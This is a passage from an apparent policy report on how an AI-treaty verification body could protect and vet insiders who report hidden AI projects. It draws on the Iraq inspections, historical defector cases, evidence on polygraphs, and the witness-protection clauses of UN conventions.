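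Insiders might care about that a great deal. One American official predicted in December that Iraqi scientists would not go to the CIA because then "they're done as Iraqis", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned*. The official thought that scientists who wanted a future in Iraq would prefer the UN, since they could then deny having betrayed their country. To keep the interviews from looking like a CIA operation, Washington suggested that the UN recruit interviewers from places such as Australia, Central Europe and India. But a scientist who talked to an Indian interviewer in Cyprus and then moved to the United States would have had trouble convincing anyone in Baghdad that they had cooperated with the UN and not the CIA.

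### What the interviews produced

By 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked to interview 16 Iraqis in private but had held no private interviews, according to the inspectors' joint statement (IAEA, 2003). One of the last people it approached arrived at the Al Hayat Hotel with an Iraqi official and refused to talk without a witness.

The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* quotes an assessment that 22 biological scientists and missile experts refused private meetings during January and early February. The 22 probably include many of the 16. Three scientists agreed, but the National Monitoring Directorate had picked them.

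A few interviews followed without Iraqi witnesses present. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes a four-hour interview with a senior scientist and interviews of about two and a half hours each with a missile expert and a chemical engineer.

The IAEA did better, interviewing 17 people it had chosen in places it had chosen. At first the interviewees refused to come without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked the IAEA to tape the conversation, and eventually two people talked in private without a tape. The agency found that most of the interviews helped significantly in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities.

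Apparently no one left Iraq to be interviewed. The IAEA had settled the terms for interviews abroad before inspections stopped in March 2003, but the Iraq Inquiry's summary of the agency's results mentions no interviews held under those terms.

### Why the scientists stayed silent

Fear of the regime is the obvious explanation. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, which led inspectors to a chicken farm where Iraq had hidden weapons documents. The regime later lured him back and killed him. Senator Patrick Leahy told the Senate that many people thought the scientists feared execution if they helped the inspectors (Congressional Record, *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*, 2003).

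The government's minders (officials who sat in on interviews) made this fear worse, but removing them did not end it. The IAEA's interviewees still wanted their interviews taped after agreeing to come alone, presumably to prove to the authorities that they had revealed nothing. The assessment of the 22 refusals similarly concluded that even if Baghdad allowed private interviews, the scientists would worry that the authorities would find out what they had said.

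American and UN officials agreed that scientists would be more likely to talk if they and their families were somewhere safe. The Iraq inspections did not test this, because no family left.

The American promise also came late. Inspectors had been at work since 27 November, and the war was only about ten weeks away. Washington made the promise to the UN, so the scientists still had to hear about it from someone they trusted. An inspector could safely explain the offer only in private, and the scientists were refusing to meet privately.

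The inspections lasted 16 weeks. UNMOVIC did not reach nearly full strength until mid-December, and few of its inspectors had worked in Iraq before. The IAEA first interviewed scientists with observers present, then on tape, and finally in two untaped conversations. This progress suggests that more time might have helped. But Baghdad may simply have allowed more as war approached, in which case the scientists were following new orders and trusted the inspectors no more than before.

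Many of the scientists who refused to talk also probably had no secret weapons to describe. Duelfer, who had wanted the 100 green cards, later led the American search for Iraq's weapons. His 2004 report found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

Scientists can be equally frightened whether or not their government has a hidden program, so their refusals to be interviewed privately are weak evidence that one exists. Suppose a scientist would refuse a private interview 95 percent of the time if the state had a hidden program and 85 percent if it didn't. One refusal should then raise a 50 percent estimate that the program exists to only 53 percent. Sixteen independent refusals would raise it to 86 percent, but refusals in a police state aren't independent. If a single order from Baghdad caused all sixteen, they provide little more evidence than one refusal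 would.

Some people with nothing to report also invent something, as the false Iraqi source "Curveball" did for German intelligence.

### Hiding one conversation among hundreds

To protect scientists who talked, the Americans wanted the UN to summon specialists repeatedly, alone and in groups of up to 50, inside and outside Iraq. Inspectors could then reach five or six key people in each of the four weapons fields without the regime working out whom or what the inspectors were after.

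From the start, an AI inspectorate could meet privately with every employee of a monitored project at regular intervals, in a building that its own staff guard and check for listening devices. Employees would come in alone and leave their phones outside. The state could watch the door, but it couldn't identify informants by who went in, because every employee would.

Attendance at private meetings would have to be compulsory. In Iraq each scientist could refuse one, so the government could order a refusal and call it the scientist's choice. If everyone must attend but nobody has to speak, a person who wants to keep quiet can sit in the room until the time is up. But an employee with a good reason to want a lawyer or colleague present would lose that protection. The body could offer independent lawyers from a list the home state doesn't control.

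Every visit should also be the same length, because a state that sees one engineer stay for three hours and the others for ten minutes knows whom to question. If a project has 500 employees and two inspectors see each of them for half an hour, the visits take 500 inspector-hours, or a little over a week for a team of ten. Three-hour visits, about as long as the private interviews in Iraq, would take the same team seven and a half weeks. The shorter visit is more realistic, but it gives an insider only enough time to explain roughly what they know and ask for help. They would have to give the details in later rounds or after reaching a safe country.

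This method hides the meeting better than it hides the source, because the choice of site can still narrow the list of suspects. Waiting longer before an inspection, or inspecting several other sites at once, would make the connection less obvious.

Some insiders will also approach inspectors themselves. In the early 1990s two Iraqi weapons specialists slipped notes to UN inspectors offering to talk, and nothing came of either offer. The Los Angeles Times account gives no reason. An AI inspectorate should at least train every inspector, including those who only count chips, to accept a note without reacting and pass it to someone who can act on it.

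### Travel limits on AI researchers

The safest way out is probably a trip the insider would have made anyway, such as a conference, a visit to a supplier or a family holiday. The inspectors in Iraq had aircraft, but the government would have recognized anyone who left on one as a witness. An ordinary trip requires no special permission from the home state unless the state has already restricted travel, as China has been doing with its AI researchers.

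The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, began surrendering their passports in March 2025, shortly after its R1 model drew worldwide attention. The authorities were also warning top AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad.

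On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now needed approval even for short trips (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). According to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, this isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of all restricted staff. These Bloomberg reports relied on anonymous sources but are consistent with China's published rules.

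The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that Chinese rules in force since July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders. The State Council's exit and entry regulation took effect on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that citizens who break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security may be unable to leave. Citizens who endanger national security while abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

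Chinese embassies can verify the facts about conduct abroad, and a provincial government can then impose the ban, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). An engineer who talked to inspectors at a foreign conference and then went home could easily fall under this rule, so a first meeting abroad may be an insider's only chance to stay abroad.

The authorities can also keep a ban secret from its target if notice might harm national security or an investigation, as The New Indian Express' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) reported. An insider might therefore learn of the ban only at the airport, when trying to leave with the whole family and its savings. A foreign passport may not fully protect an insider, because Chinese law might also allow exit bans on foreigners who violate export controls, according to *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*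 (2026) from CISTEC, a Japanese export-control center.

The travel limits seem to apply mainly to founders, executives and top researchers. Technicians, builders and suppliers' employees may still be able to travel, and a verification body might learn more from them than from the famous scientists whom a government watches most closely.

The United States does not require private AI researchers to get permission to travel abroad. But Americans with security clearances generally need approval for foreign trips, and a secret government project would employ mostly people with clearances.

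### Families, timing and embassies

Moving the whole family at once is safest for them if it works, but it is also the most conspicuous option, because a joint application for permission to travel could reveal the plan. Relatives could leave separately, for instance when a child goes to study abroad, but this takes months and leaves the last person exposed. The body also has to decide in advance who counts as family. The American promise covered "some" relatives, and an insider who would have to leave a parent behind may well stay.

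A treaty could require the home state to let these people leave. That would help if the state wanted to be seen to comply, but invoking the right would identify the insider. The right is most useful for relatives still in the country once the insider's name is known.

The body must also be ready to inspect as soon as the insider is out. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, estimated that inspectors would have to reach a site within 24 to 48 hours of a defection, before Iraq could clean it up. An Iraqi team under Saddam Hussein's son Qusai moved research and removed evidence after defections. A government could delete an AI project's files even faster, though it would need longer to empty a building of chips.

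Inspectors have more time to act if the insider leaves on an ordinary trip. If an engineer takes the family on a ten-day holiday, the employer may notice nothing until the eleventh day. The body could spend the first week questioning the engineer and checking the answers, then call the inspection before anyone expects the family back. If the engineer disappeared on a working day, the inspectors would have only hours before the employer noticed.

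If the border is closed to the family, they might take refuge in a foreign embassy. Police normally can't enter an embassy without permission, but the family would still be inside the home state and would need its consent to leave. Many governments also don't recognise any right to asylum in an embassy. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife, Li Shuxian, entered the US embassy in Beijing after the Tiananmen Square crackdown in June 1989 and stayed for more than a year before China let them leave.

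A desperate insider might see the inspectors' own guarded building as another refuge and refuse to leave after an interview. Sheltering the insider there would reveal who had talked and could lead the home state to stop sending employees to the building. Before opening the building, the body would need to decide whether it would ever let someone stay, and it would need to tell insiders the answer at their first meeting.

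## Telling genuine insiders from planted informants and fabricators

If a verification body offers relocation, governments may plant informants, and fabricators may invent violations to get a new life abroad. The body can err by admitting a planted informant, believing a fabricator, or rejecting a genuine insider.

A planted informant can learn how the body works and who else talks to it. A fabricator can send inspectors to an innocent site and make the next report harder to believe. A genuine insider whom the body rejects may go to prison, and other insiders may hear about it and stay silent. Stricter screening keeps out more planted informants and fabricators but also rejects more genuine insiders.

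### What a screen would get wrong

Suppose that 100 people apply for relocation, 5 of them planted, and that a screen flags 80 percent of planted informants and 10 percent of genuine applicants. On average, it would flag 4 planted informants and 9.5 genuine applicants. If the body turned away everyone flagged, it would reject more than two genuine insiders for every planted informant it stopped, and one planted informant would still pass.

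The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who are planted.

| Plants among 100 applicants | Plants flagged | Genuine people flagged | Share of flagged who are genuine | Plants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 93% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 70% | 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 33% | 4 |
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 11% | 10 |

If fewer than about 11 percent of applicants are plants, a flagged applicant is more likely to be genuine than planted. The body wouldn't know the percentage, because it would never hear about the plants who passed. The percentage could also rise, since a government has more reason to send plants once it sees that the body acts on what insiders report.

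A second check on the flagged applicants helps a lot if it is independent of the first. An interviewer who has read a colleague's suspicions is not independent. With the same error rates, an independent second check would again flag 3.2 of the 4 plants but only about one of the 9.5 genuine people. But 1.8 plants would now get through on average, instead of one.

### What each check can catch

The body first has to establish who the applicant is and whether they worked where they say. It can't contact the employer, but it can compare the applicant's account with staff lists the home state has declared, published papers, and the memories of former colleagues who now live abroad. Asking about one person could expose them, so the body should ask about several people at once. An applicant from a covert project may be able to document only a cover job.

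Interviewers can then ask about things that only someone at the site would know, such as which cooling system failed last winter. Inspectors who have visited the site can supply unpublished details. A few questions should contain a deliberate mistake, such as the name of a manager who doesn't exist, because a fabricator may play along. But every question also reveals something about what the body knows, so interviewers should begin with open questions and include some about sites that don't interest the body.

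These two checks work much better against fabricators than against planted informants. A government can send a real engineer who has spent ten years at the right company and will answer nearly every question truthfully.

Documents can help show that an insider is genuine, but people forge them. In October 2002 the US government obtained papers describing an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger, and the CIA left them unexamined for months. The IAEA recognised them as forgeries as soon as it received copies, according to *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the Silberman-Robb Commission's report to President George W. Bush on the intelligence failure. The papers had forged signatures and wrong job titles, and one gave the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

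A forger today could use AI to avoid mistakes like these, so the body should prefer evidence that is hard to fake. An insider might bring copies of a model saved at two points in its training. The body could rerun the training from the first copy and check whether it produces the second. Baker and colleagues propose partial reruns like this to check declared training. A match would show that someone had trained the model, but not where. Copying the files could also put the insider in more danger than anything else they do.

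Outside corroboration is the most useful check if it tests the disputed claim. Suppose an applicant describes a secret training run in a particular building, and a satellite image confirms the building's layout. If the image would match 95 percent of true stories and 90 percent of invented ones (a fabricator may have visited the place), it raises the estimated probability that the story is true from 50 to only 51 percent. If the applicant instead mentions a new power line that would appear in 80 percent of true cases and 10 percent of false ones, finding it would raise the estimate from 50 to 89 percent.

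Finally, interviewers should ask about the same events again after some weeks, ideally with a colleague who hasn't read the first account. They should not treat every inconsistency as a lie, because frightened people forget dates, while someone who has rehearsed a script may repeat it perfectly.

### Polygraphs

A receiving state may want applicants to take a polygraph test, in which an examiner asks questions while a machine records heart rate, breathing and sweating. The test detects lies better than chance, but not accurately enough to decide who should be relocated.

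The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence to advise on screening staff at US nuclear laboratories. Its example assumes 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research justified. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it to avoid failing loyal employees, only 39 of them would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

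At those error rates, the sensitive setting would flag 4 of the 5 plants among the body's 100 applicants, along with about 15 genuine insiders. The lenient setting would flag one plant and almost no genuine insiders.

Real results would probably be worse than the council's estimate of accuracy. The 57 studies behind it all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which participants had little to lose. An intelligence service could train its informant to control the responses that the machine measures. A genuine insider might fail out of fear. The council cited evidence that truthful people can react like liars when others already believe them guilty.

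The evidence has hardly improved since. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed later research on the most common form of the test and found that the council's main conclusions still stood. AI does not seem to have solved the problem either. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports critics' arguments that software that scans speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and will compound errors. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn against the certainty that polygraphs seem to offer.

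Scher suggests adding lie detection to interviews, because even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. The National Research Council would also let a failed test trigger an investigation, but nothing more. Some people do confess during polygraph tests, though the Council found no evidence that they confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a fake one they believe is real. It worried more that officials would trust a passed test and relax their other precautions. A body that accepted polygraphs to satisfy a receiving state should therefore never let a pass replace another check.

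*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes a different procedure, the Concealed Information Test, which looks for signs that a person recognises a particular detail. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, examiners using this test correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. They had already excluded five other people, some of whom had tried to disrupt the recordings by breathing deeply or moving their fingers. If those five count as failures, the test caught 15 of 20 guilty people.

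The Concealed Information Test has limited use here because an insider wants to show what they know, and interviewers can ask. It might reveal that an applicant recognises the name of an intelligence officer they deny knowing, but the body would first need to know that name.

### Curveball: a detailed story that nobody checked

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" made up a story that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and told it to German intelligence. From January 2000 to September 2001, the US Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports from him. They were the main basis for the American conclusion in October 2002 that Iraq had biological weapons.

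The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball. They said that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he knew no English. One American met him in May 2000, for a medical check, and found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The Defense Department's collectors saw their job as only passing reports along, and left analysts to judge whether the reports were credible. The analysts believed Curveball largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. American contractors confirmed that his design would work, but this showed only that he was a competent engineer.

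Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts discounted this evidence and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. After the war, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall.

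An employment check might have exposed him years earlier, although it would have been hard to do while Saddam Hussein was in power. Counting the sources properly would have been easier. The October 2002 estimate referred to multiple sources, but two besides him had supplied one report each, and the Defense Department had already identified another as a fabricator without withdrawing his report. A verification body should record the source of every claim and, when it discredits a source, find and correct every assessment that relied on that source.

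Curveball's case also shows how relocation can affect what a source says. In December 2002, a CIA officer observed that Curveball had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement and became less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card. The CIA later suspected that he had lied to gain permanent asylum, and the commission reported no evidence that any organisation had directed him. The German officer in charge told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that Curveball's handlers had always described his claims as "not proven". That caveat largely disappeared as the reports passed from one agency to the next.

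### Nosenko: a defector the CIA would not believe

The CIA made the opposite mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in early 1964. He said the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before assassinating President Kennedy. The claim was suspiciously convenient for Moscow, and an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned the CIA that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

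The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years, much of the time in a specially built cell, without charging him with a crime. He had exaggerated his rank, and he had invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow so that the Americans would take him at once. His interrogators treated these lies as signs of a KGB plot, but a frightened defector with a true story might tell the same ones.

Officers who suspected Nosenko could explain away evidence in his favour. He helped the Americans find dozens of microphones in their Moscow embassy, but a sceptic could reply that the KGB had given up the microphones to make him credible. Polygraphs didn't settle the matter either. Examiners reported deception in 1964 and 1966 and truthfulness in 1968. His handlers had also decided before the 1964 test to tell him he had failed.

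The CIA eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine, compensated him and hired him as a consultant. Some officers who had worked on the case never agreed, and a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that he had lied about Oswald. An AI inspectorate should expect some cases to stay unresolved for years, and it needs to give applicants decent living conditions in the meantime. It should also write down in advance what evidence would clear an applicant, so that a suspicious officer can't keep raising the standard. Someone who did not open the case should then review it.

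### Coached and bribed witnesses in The Hague

The International Criminal Court had trouble with intermediaries in its first trial, in which prosecutors accused the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of using child soldiers. Investigators could not move safely in the region, so they relied on local intermediaries to find and contact witnesses. In 2012 the judges found that three of them might have encouraged witnesses to lie, and refused to rely on the testimony of most of the supposed child soldiers the prosecution called. They still convicted Lubanga, partly because videos showed recruits who were visibly under 15.

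An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if insiders are introduced to it by friends, exile groups or paid smugglers. It should record each insider's own account as early as possible and find out who has already helped prepare that account.

In the other case, the false witnesses appeared for the defence. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was on trial for crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. In 2016 the court convicted him and four associates of offences that involved bribing or coaching 14 defence witnesses. One associate recruited men to pose as former soldiers, gave them invented military careers and insignia, and promised them money and relocation to Europe. Money transfers and intercepted phone calls helped expose the scheme.

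A recruiter could promise relocation in a verification body's name, so the body should publish what it offers and make clear that nobody can sell access to it. Applicants who tell matching stories may have the same coach, so interviewers should question them separately and find out how they know one another.

### What protection should depend on

If the body protects people according to the value of their information, it encourages them to exaggerate. It also fails to protect a technician who goes to prison for truthfully reporting one small fact. Protection should instead depend on the danger a person faces for reporting in good faith. The body could still pay a separate reward for valuable information.

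The danger a person faces at home is an imperfect test of whether they are a genuine insider, because a fabricator can create that danger. Someone who publicly accuses a government of running a secret AI project may be unsafe at home even if the project doesn't exist. The body could refuse that person a reward and long-term support, but it should not send them back to be tortured.

Granting benefits in stages makes fabrication less attractive. Suppose an applicant values a temporary stay at 10 and permanent residence at a further 100, and vetting catches 60 percent of fabricators. If the body grants everything on arrival, a fabricator gains 110. If it withholds permanent residence until the applicant passes vetting, the fabricator's expected gain falls to 50. For a genuine insider with a 10 percent chance of failing the vetting, the expected gain falls only from 110 to 100.

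But that 10 percent would frighten someone who can never go home. Safety, housing and a basic income should therefore start on arrival and continue even while doubts remain. Permanent residence could come after a fixed period, say a year, unless the body finds proof of serious deception. A modest payment on arrival would still help persuade insiders to report, and the body could hold back any larger reward until it has confirmed the information.

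Each stage should depend on time and on honest participation in interviews. If it depended on new revelations, an insider who had already told everything would have a reason to invent more. Curveball's reports "improved" significantly over time, which was one of the CIA officer's reasons for distrusting him.

The body also has to limit what a planted informant could learn after passing its screening. Insiders shouldn't meet one another, live in the same building or hear how the body confirmed their claims. The body may want to hire a relocated engineer as an adviser, since few people know more about hidden projects. The engineer could analyse published material, but access to current cases would let a planted informant collect the information their government wanted.

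### Who may see the file

An insider's file would be valuable to several governments, and an AI inspectorate would employ people from all of them. Barring only the home state's nationals from the file would leave it open to that state's rivals and make the process look partisan. The body could assign vetting to a small team from states with little stake in the dispute, though such states may be hard to find.

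It could also divide each insider's file. Protection officers would know the insider's name and family but not the technical details. Analysts would see the claims under a code number, and the officials who authorise inspections would see only a summary of the evidence. This doesn't fully hide the source if only a few people could have made the claim. It also makes vetting worse if the analyst who spots a contradiction can't question the insider, so each case needs at least one person who sees everything, and that person would be an obvious target for spies.

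The accused state will want to see the evidence as well. In 2010 judges halted the Lubanga trial for several months because the prosecutor would not disclose an intermediary's identity to the defence before protection was in place. An inspectorate can avoid some of these disputes by treating an insider's report only as a reason to inspect. Its formal finding would then rest on chips, records or files that inspectors found themselves.

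### Vetting without an intelligence service

A verification body could do much of the vetting alone, using its own inspectors, declarations from states, commercial satellite images and direct access to the applicant. The IAEA, for example, determined that the Niger papers were forged without using spies.

The verification body would struggle to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. The evidence is in intercepted messages, secret travel records and reports from other agents, which only governments have. The body would have to ask some governments for help, and each request would reveal its interest in a particular person. It could reduce this risk by submitting the name in a batch of mostly irrelevant ones.

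A government asked about an applicant might give a bare "yes" or "no" that the body couldn't check, or might want to discredit an insider who had exposed one of its allies. The body should treat the answer as one piece of evidence and ask how the government knows. If three intelligence services warn about the same person, they may all be repeating one source. The receiving state will run its own security checks, but the body should always question the applicant directly rather than rely on someone else's summary, as the Americans did with Curveball.

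### Reports planted to trigger an inspection

A state could use a false report to get inspectors into a rival's most sensitive sites. Suppose its intelligence service recruits a technician at one of the rival's military data centers. The technician falsely tells the inspectorate that one hall is running a forbidden training job. Everything else in the account is true, so the technician passes the identity check and answers every question about the site. The inspectorate can't check the claim with satellite images, because they don't show what the chips are computing.

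Suppose a state plants a technician who gives the verification body a false report about a rival's facility, and inspectors demand access at short notice. The state behind the report might have a national on the inspection team or obtain the findings later, and it could watch which people and equipment its rival hurried out of the building. The rival would look guilty if it delayed access, and if the inspectors found nothing, the technician could say the staff had deleted the files.

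A home state could also plant a false report about itself. Inspecting a site and finding no violation would embarrass the inspectorate, and after two or three such inspections the council might refuse to act on a genuine report.

The best safeguard is to separate the decision to protect someone from the decision to inspect. The body can move a family to safety on fairly weak evidence, because a mistake would do limited harm. An intrusive inspection should require evidence that doesn't come from the applicant or from a state that would benefit, such as chip sales that don't match the declared total. The body could start with a routine visit or questions about the declaration, and it could keep nationals of rival states off the inspection team. Inspectors could also stay in the disputed hall and check its computing jobs without copying the models.

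Vetting an insider takes time, which a real violator could use to destroy evidence. If the insider has already vanished from work, the body would sometimes have to choose between inspecting on one person's word and losing the evidence.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if they consider the request frivolous or abusive. The council can also consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay for the inspection. No state has ever used the procedure, as Scher notes, so these safeguards are untested. They were also designed for requests that states make openly. A planted insider conceals which state is responsible, so the inspectorate may have nobody to penalise except the insider.

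## What existing treaties require states to do for witnesses and reporting persons

A verification body that believes an insider is genuine needs a state to take them in. The drafters of an AI agreement would probably start from the promises states have already made to people who expose crimes.

None of the three treaties that matter most requires a state to admit a witness or reporting person from abroad. The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000) covers groups such as mafias and smuggling rings, and the UN Convention against Corruption (2003) covers bribery, embezzlement and related offences. Almost every state has joined both, including the United States and China. The newest, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025.

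### Organised crime and corruption

Under these treaties, a state that "shall take" a measure has to act, while one that "shall consider" a measure has to think about it seriously but can decide against it.

Article 24 of the organised crime convention requires states to take appropriate measures to protect witnesses from retaliation and intimidation. It covers people who testify in criminal proceedings and, "as appropriate", their relatives and others close to them. The measures may include moving a witness and hiding their identity, as far as this is "necessary and feasible", so relocation is optional even within the witness's own country. For moves abroad, states need only consider making agreements with one another.

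The duty also applies only "within its means". A state without money or trained police can do less, and officials can judge case by case whether a threat justifies protection.

Article 25 requires states to assist and protect victims, again within their means, and to give them a way to seek compensation. It would help few AI insiders, since a hidden training run usually has no identifiable victim.

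Article 32 of the corruption convention nearly repeats the witness clause. It adds expert witnesses and drops the words "in criminal proceedings", so it may also protect people who testify at other kinds of hearings.

Someone who reports corruption but never testifies falls under Article 33, which is much weaker. States need only consider protecting a reporting person, meaning anyone who reports an offence to the competent authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The article doesn't mention relatives or relocation. It concerns "unjustified treatment", and a government that prosecutes someone for revealing secrets will say the prosecution is justified. Most AI insiders would report without testifying, because their reports would lead to an inspection and not a trial.

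Article 26 of the organised crime convention and Article 37 of the corruption convention require states to encourage people who took part in a crime to help the authorities, and to protect them as they would protect witnesses. An accountant who hid bribes and then informed on the others has a claim to that protection, but a colleague who reported the bribery and had no part in it has one only if they testify. Many AI insiders will have worked on the project they expose, so an AI treaty on this pattern might give them the stronger protection. But they would have to admit to an offence first, and states need only consider granting them immunity or a lighter sentence.

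| Clause | Who it covers | What states must do | What states need only consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised crime, Article 24 | Witnesses in criminal proceedings, and people close to them | Protect them, within the state's means | Agreements on relocating them abroad |
| Organised crime, Article 25 | Victims | Assist and protect them, within the state's means | – |
| Organised crime, Article 26 | Participants who help the authorities | Encourage them to help, and protect them like witnesses | Immunity or a lighter sentence |
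| Corruption, Article 32 | Witnesses and experts who testify, and people close to them | Protect them, within the state's means | Agreements on relocating them abroad |
| Corruption, Article 33 | Anyone who reports in good faith and on reasonable grounds | – | Protection from unjustified treatment |
| Corruption, Article 37 | Participants who help the authorities | Encourage them to help, and protect them like witnesses | Immunity or a lighter sentence |
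| Cybercrime, Article 33 | Witnesses who testify, inform or otherwise cooperate, and people close to them | Protect them, within the state's means | Agreements on relocating them abroad |

### The cybercrime convention

The cybercrime convention partly closes the gap in protection between witnesses and reporting persons. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the mandatory clause covers witnesses who testify, those who "provide information" in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and those who otherwise cooperate with investigators. A person who only reports an offence could therefore qualify, although a state might argue that the word "witnesses" still excludes someone investigators have not questioned. The convention treats relocation abroad as the older treaties do.

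This wording doesn't bind anyone yet. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the convention and three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three ratifying states as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and shows that China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union have signed. The United States has not.

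All three of those states have opted out of the paragraph that lets another state take a dispute about the convention to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam has also declared that the convention's provisions are not self-executing, so a reporting person there could not rely on the witness clause in court until Vietnam had put it into national law. An AI agreement could have the same two problems even if its witness clause were much better.

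### Arms control treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear safeguards agreements are closer in purpose to an AI agreement, but neither protects an individual who reports a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a state can request a challenge inspection, and inspectors may interview staff at a site only with representatives of the inspected state present. The nuclear agreements let the IAEA consider information from any source, which could include an insider, but they don't make anyone responsible for that insider's safety.

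### What states have done

Governments review one another's compliance with the corruption convention. By 2017 the first round of reviews had found that a considerable number of countries had proper witness protection programs, some of them generous. These programs generally accepted witnesses of any nationality. Other countries, especially in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, had no comprehensive program. Many of them could not guard witnesses well, give them new identities or relocate them. Some had passed laws but not put them into practice.

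Reviewers did not automatically treat the lack of a program as a breach. They found one small country compliant without one, partly because anyone relocated within it would be easy to find. They suggested that another small state join a regional program, and that a third make arrangements with its neighbours case by case. One country protected witnesses only in cases with a maximum sentence of at least ten years, which excluded some corruption offences. Reviewers let this larger gap pass too, apparently accepting that the country had to ration its resources. The phrase "within its means" therefore gives states considerable leeway.

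The reviews encouraged states to interpret "witness" broadly, to include anyone who contributes evidence or seems willing to, even if they may never testify. A state that did this could give a reporting person the stronger protection for witnesses without any change to the treaty.

Some countries have since improved their laws. Botswana, Senegal and Gabon reported new or amended whistleblower laws passed alongside the reviews or in response to them, according to the UNCAC Coalition (2026), a network of civil society groups that monitors the convention. A second phase of reviews will start in 2027 and is supposed to examine how the convention works in practice. If reviewers ask about relocation abroad and governments answer, this phase could show how often states do it.

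### The conference resolutions

The states that have joined the corruption convention meet every two years, and at their December 2023 meeting in Atlanta they adopted a resolution on reporting persons. Its preamble treats employees who report corruption at work, whom some countries call whistleblowers, as one group of reporting persons among others (United Nations, 2023).

The resolution asks states to let employees go to the authorities without first complaining inside their organisation. It encourages states to ensure that employers can't use non-disclosure agreements to punish people for reporting corruption. It also invites them to define good faith as a reasonable belief that the information is true, whatever the person's motives, so an engineer who reports out of anger at a manager, or for a reward, can still be acting in good faith. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) was to convene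 experts and produce a study of good practice, if it had the money.

A second resolution from Atlanta, on corruption involving organised crime, lists reporting persons beside witnesses, which the convention itself does not do, and extends protection to relatives "as appropriate". But it only "encourages" states to act, within their means.

Such resolutions guide states but are not considered legally binding, as the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026) explains. The next conference, in Doha in December 2025, adopted eleven more. None was devoted to reporting persons, and the one that was partly about AI concerned using it to fight corruption.

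### When the state is the offender

These treaties are designed for governments that want the crime exposed. The police guard a witness because a prosecutor needs the testimony, and a foreign state that takes the witness in helps the prosecutor. If an AI insider exposes the government itself, no prosecutor will ask for police protection or relocation abroad.

The organised crime convention's rule on safe conduct assumes that witnesses can go home. If a witness travels to another country to testify at its request, that country may not arrest them for anything they did before they left home. The protection lapses if the witness stays voluntarily for 15 days after learning that the authorities no longer need them. This is sensible for an ordinary witness, but an AI insider needs protection from the home state, especially after the questioning is over.

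Corruption cases sometimes raise the same difficulty, because the accused may be a minister. The reviews found that witnesses hesitated to tell the truth when the accused had political influence, and that some prosecutions failed for lack of testimony.

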